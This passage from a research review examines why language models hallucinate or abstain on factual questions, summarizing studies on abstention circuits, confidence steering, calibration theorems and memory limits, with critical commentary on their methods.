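If this account is right, learning more names can increase hallucination. Imagine a small model that recognizes 30 of 100 scientists and knows the birth years of 20, and a large model that recognizes 90 and knows the birth years of 60. Each gives a birth year only when it recognizes the name, so the small model gives 10 wrong answers and the large one gives 30. The small model therefore answers wrongly for 10 of the 80 birth years it doesn't know (12.5%), and the large model for 30 of 40 (75%). A third of the answers each model gives are wrong, even though the large model knows three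 times as many birth years.

This account fits the errors in KGHaluBench where a model recognizes the subject but gets a fact about it wrong. But it assumes that models refuse by default, and not every model seems to. GPT-4o-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question, though it is very unlikely to have recognized all the subjects.

### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model may answer even when its activations show that a question is unanswerable. The study tested ten instruction-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of five families. Half of the questions were unanswerable. In one of the three question sets, KUQ, the unanswerable questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems. In the other two, they came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information.

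Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers defined a margin as the highest score among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest among 17 tokens that usually begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unknown" or "Unfortunately". The sign of this margin correctly predicted whether a model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) 97.6% of the time.

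The table gives averages over the three sets, with the smaller model first. AUROC here measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Family | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B → 9B | 0.76 → 0.82 | 34% → 11% | 27% → 45% |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | 0.75 → 0.88 | 41% → 26% | 25% → 16% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.72 → 0.81 | 32% → 21% | 39% → 45% |
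| Ministral 3, 3B → 14B | 0.82 → 0.87 | 24% → 36% | 29% → 9% |
| Phi-4, 4B → 14B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 32% → 16% | 21% → 37% |

In every family, the larger model had greater awareness, as measured by AUROC, but it did not always give fewer false answers. The larger Ministral answered more of the questions it should have answered and more of those it should have declined. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models gave fewer false answers but also declined more questions they should have answered, so part of their improvement came from a higher threshold for answering. Only the larger Gemma both gave fewer false answers and declined fewer questions it should have answered.

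The trend is weaker on KUQ, the only dataset in which the model has no passage to read. There, AUROC rose with model size in three families but fell slightly in Qwen and Phi. Some of the average gain may therefore come from larger models being better at reading.

Nguyen and colleagues attached adjustable gates to some of each model's components to find which ones determine the margin. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. They call the components whose gates resisted this pressure the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2% and 12% of each model's components. The larger model had the smaller share in every family, but this result is almost automatic because the researchers screened about 80 candidates in each model regardless of its size.

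They call some of these components "commitment-promoting" and the others, which tend to come later in the model, "abstention-promoting". They attribute false answers to a push toward answering that builds up and that the later push toward abstaining is often too weak to reverse.

The researchers tested this by amplifying each kind of component. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%, as a higher threshold for answering would. Amplifying the same components a thousandfold was less effective, and models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components a thousandfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstention. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstention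 signal is inherently weaker. But such extreme amplification overrides most of what the model has computed, so it may reveal little about how the model normally works.

Models answered more often after the researchers removed their commitment-promoting components, although the name suggests they would abstain more. They switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. Their AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random components, so the commitment-promoting components seem to supply much of a model's ability to recognize unanswerable questions. The name is misleading because the method labels a component by comparing how much it favors answering on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by its overall effect.

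A small classifier that read the circuit's activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the models' own margins on the same test questions. Classifiers that read random components averaged about 0.76. The models therefore contained information that their own decisions didn't use, and changing the threshold alone couldn't recover it. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on questions of the same kinds as the training questions and by 6.9 on two new sets, so part of the benefit was specific to the training questions.

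The study didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which account for nearly all the errors on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. Like AbstentionBench, it is therefore only indirect evidence about closed-book hallucination.

### Raising and lowering confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing factual recall. It uses SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four possible answers. The models first had to choose one of the four, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

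In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer and chose correctly 63.7% of the time. When it could later abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions, 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the questions' general difficulty or their topic and wording.

Yet GPT-4o used its confidence poorly. The share of its answers that were right rose only from 64% to 69%. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence, which means that if it had kept only the most confident 43% of its first-round answers, at least 81% of those would have been right. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the second prompt, which urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, made the model reject answers it had been fairly sure of.

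For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to its activations on new questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

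The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest downward push to 7.0% at the strongest upward push. Correct answers rose from about 20 to 50 per hundred questions and wrong answers from about 14 to 43, so only about half of the additional answers were right. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26% to changes in how it used that confidence.

That split is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstention option, and they measured the change in confidence the same way. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so this measure is nearly the same as the decision itself. The experiment shows convincingly that changing these activations changes how often a model abstains, but it is weaker evidence that the activations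 represent a belief about whether the answer is right.

In Gemma, abstention depended strongly on confidence, but confidence predicted correctness only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.62. Predicting correctness directly from the activations did no better, at 0.59. Making better use of confidence would prevent few errors unless confidence itself became a better predictor of correctness.

The study also found that a model's threshold for abstaining can depend on how the prompt is worded. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated percentage. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained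 on only 4% of questions when first given the option.

The four models in the analysis came from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Multiple choice also shows the model the right answer among the options, which SimpleQA normally doesn't.

### When a little knowledge makes abstaining harder

The familiar-name account gives one reason why a model that knows more might guess more. The Māori example from Kalai and colleagues gives another. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, and a fluent one can answer nearly all of them, but a model that knows some Māori has to judge each question separately.

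Kalai and colleagues add that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A model that can answer only 6% of questions correctly could be well calibrated by reporting 6% confidence on every one. It would then decline them all at any reasonable confidence threshold for answering.

In practice, small models often answer when they don't know. GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20b knew few of the answers on SimpleQA but almost never abstained, and Qwen3-4B was wildly overconfident before Wu and colleagues trained it. gpt-5-thinking-nano also knew little, but it abstained on more than half of the questions. These results don't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who claim only that knowing its limits can be easier for a small model. But they show that developers can't rely on a small model to recognize its limits without suitable training.

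The boundary of a model's knowledge is also unusually easy to see in this example. Most factual tests ask in English about awards, footballers and dates. A small model has read a lot of English text on these subjects and knows some of the answers, so it is like the model that knows some Māori. The only simple rule it could follow is to treat all obscure questions as too hard.

A theorem in Kalai and colleagues' paper covers base models of any size and facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses Alan Turing's estimate that, in a large sample, the share of observations that occur only once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave.

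A well-calibrated base model has learned that such sentences usually contain a date, so it gives one for these people too and is almost always wrong. The theorem therefore predicts an error rate of at least about 20%. The same researchers' later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), has a proof in its supplement that starts from the same estimate.

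This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because even a larger model trained on the same text can't memorize a birthday that isn't in the text. The limit doesn't apply after post-training, which can teach a model to abstain where ordinary text would give a date.

### Too little memory for the facts

Even a model that has seen every fact may not have room to store them all exactly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out the best possible use of too little memory. They imagine an enormous set of plausible statements, of which a small, random selection is true. The training data contains every true statement and no errors, so any statement outside it is false. The model stores a limited amount of information about this data and must then give any statement a confidence between 0 and 1.

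These assumptions remove most of the usual causes of hallucination, but some remains. Under the standard training loss for estimating probabilities, the best strategy is to give every true statement the same high confidence. Most false statements get a confidence of zero, but a share of them, q, get exactly the same high confidence as the true ones. If the model can store b bits (binary digits) per fact, then

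q = 2^(−b)

With 5 bits per fact, the model accepts one false statement in 32. With 10 bits, it accepts one in 1,024.

A thought experiment explains the formula. Suppose there is a long list of rules, each of which accepts a random one in 32 of all statements. The chance that a given rule accepts all n true statements is (1/32)^n, so we would have to search about 32^n rules to find one that does. Recording that rule's position in the list takes about 5n bits, or 5 bits per fact, which is far less memory than writing out the facts. The model can then recognize every true statement by applying the rule, but the rule also accepts one in 32 of the false ones.

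False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so accepting even one in 32 of them produces many errors. Each person has 364 false birthdays, and at that rate the model would accept about 11 of them as confidently as the real one. Its AUROC for separating true statements from false ones would still be 0.98, because it gives most false statements a confidence of zero. But no confidence threshold could remove the 11 false dates without also removing the real one.

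A model could hallucinate less by forgetting some facts. In a second version of the problem, the model accepts or rejects each statement. With 5 bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every true statement also accepts one in 32 false ones. If it may reject half of the true statements, it accepts only about one in 4,096 false ones. Limited memory therefore forces a trade-off between false answers and lost facts, but doesn't by itself determine the hallucination rate. The standard loss discourages forgetting because the penalty for giving a true statement zero confidence is infinite.

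Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models that learned 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave most false strings low confidence, but some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 identification numbers or ISBNs (book identifiers), and its results were within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Giving more weight to recognizing true strings made the small models accept more false ones.

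In this theory, how much a model hallucinates depends on its memory per fact. Doubling a model's memory for the same facts, from 5 bits each to 10, reduces the number of false statements it accepts by about 97%. If the number of facts it learns also doubles, it still has 5 bits per fact and accepts the same share of false statements as before. A larger model usually has more memory and knows more facts, so the theorem alone can't predict whether it will hallucinate less.

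It is also unclear how much memory limits a frontier model. Storing 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits each, and the small models trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for billions of such facts. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for isolated facts is far smaller, because language and reasoning take up capacity first and training discourages pure memorization. When they fine-tuned Qwen by adjusting a small set of added parameters, it stored only about 0.2 to 0.3 bits per added parameter. They didn't measure this for a commercial model.

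The theorem is about judging statements that someone else supplies, but a closed-book question requires the model to produce the answer. Many real facts also follow patterns, so they take less capacity to store than random numbers. The theory therefore applies best to isolated details such as dates and reference numbers.

Guo and Li also describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. For people who appeared only four times in the training text, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about 40% of the time. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost everything about these people wrong, and it wrote fluent false profiles instead of leaving the details out. Guo and Li don't mention any examples of abstention in its training, so it may have had none to learn from.
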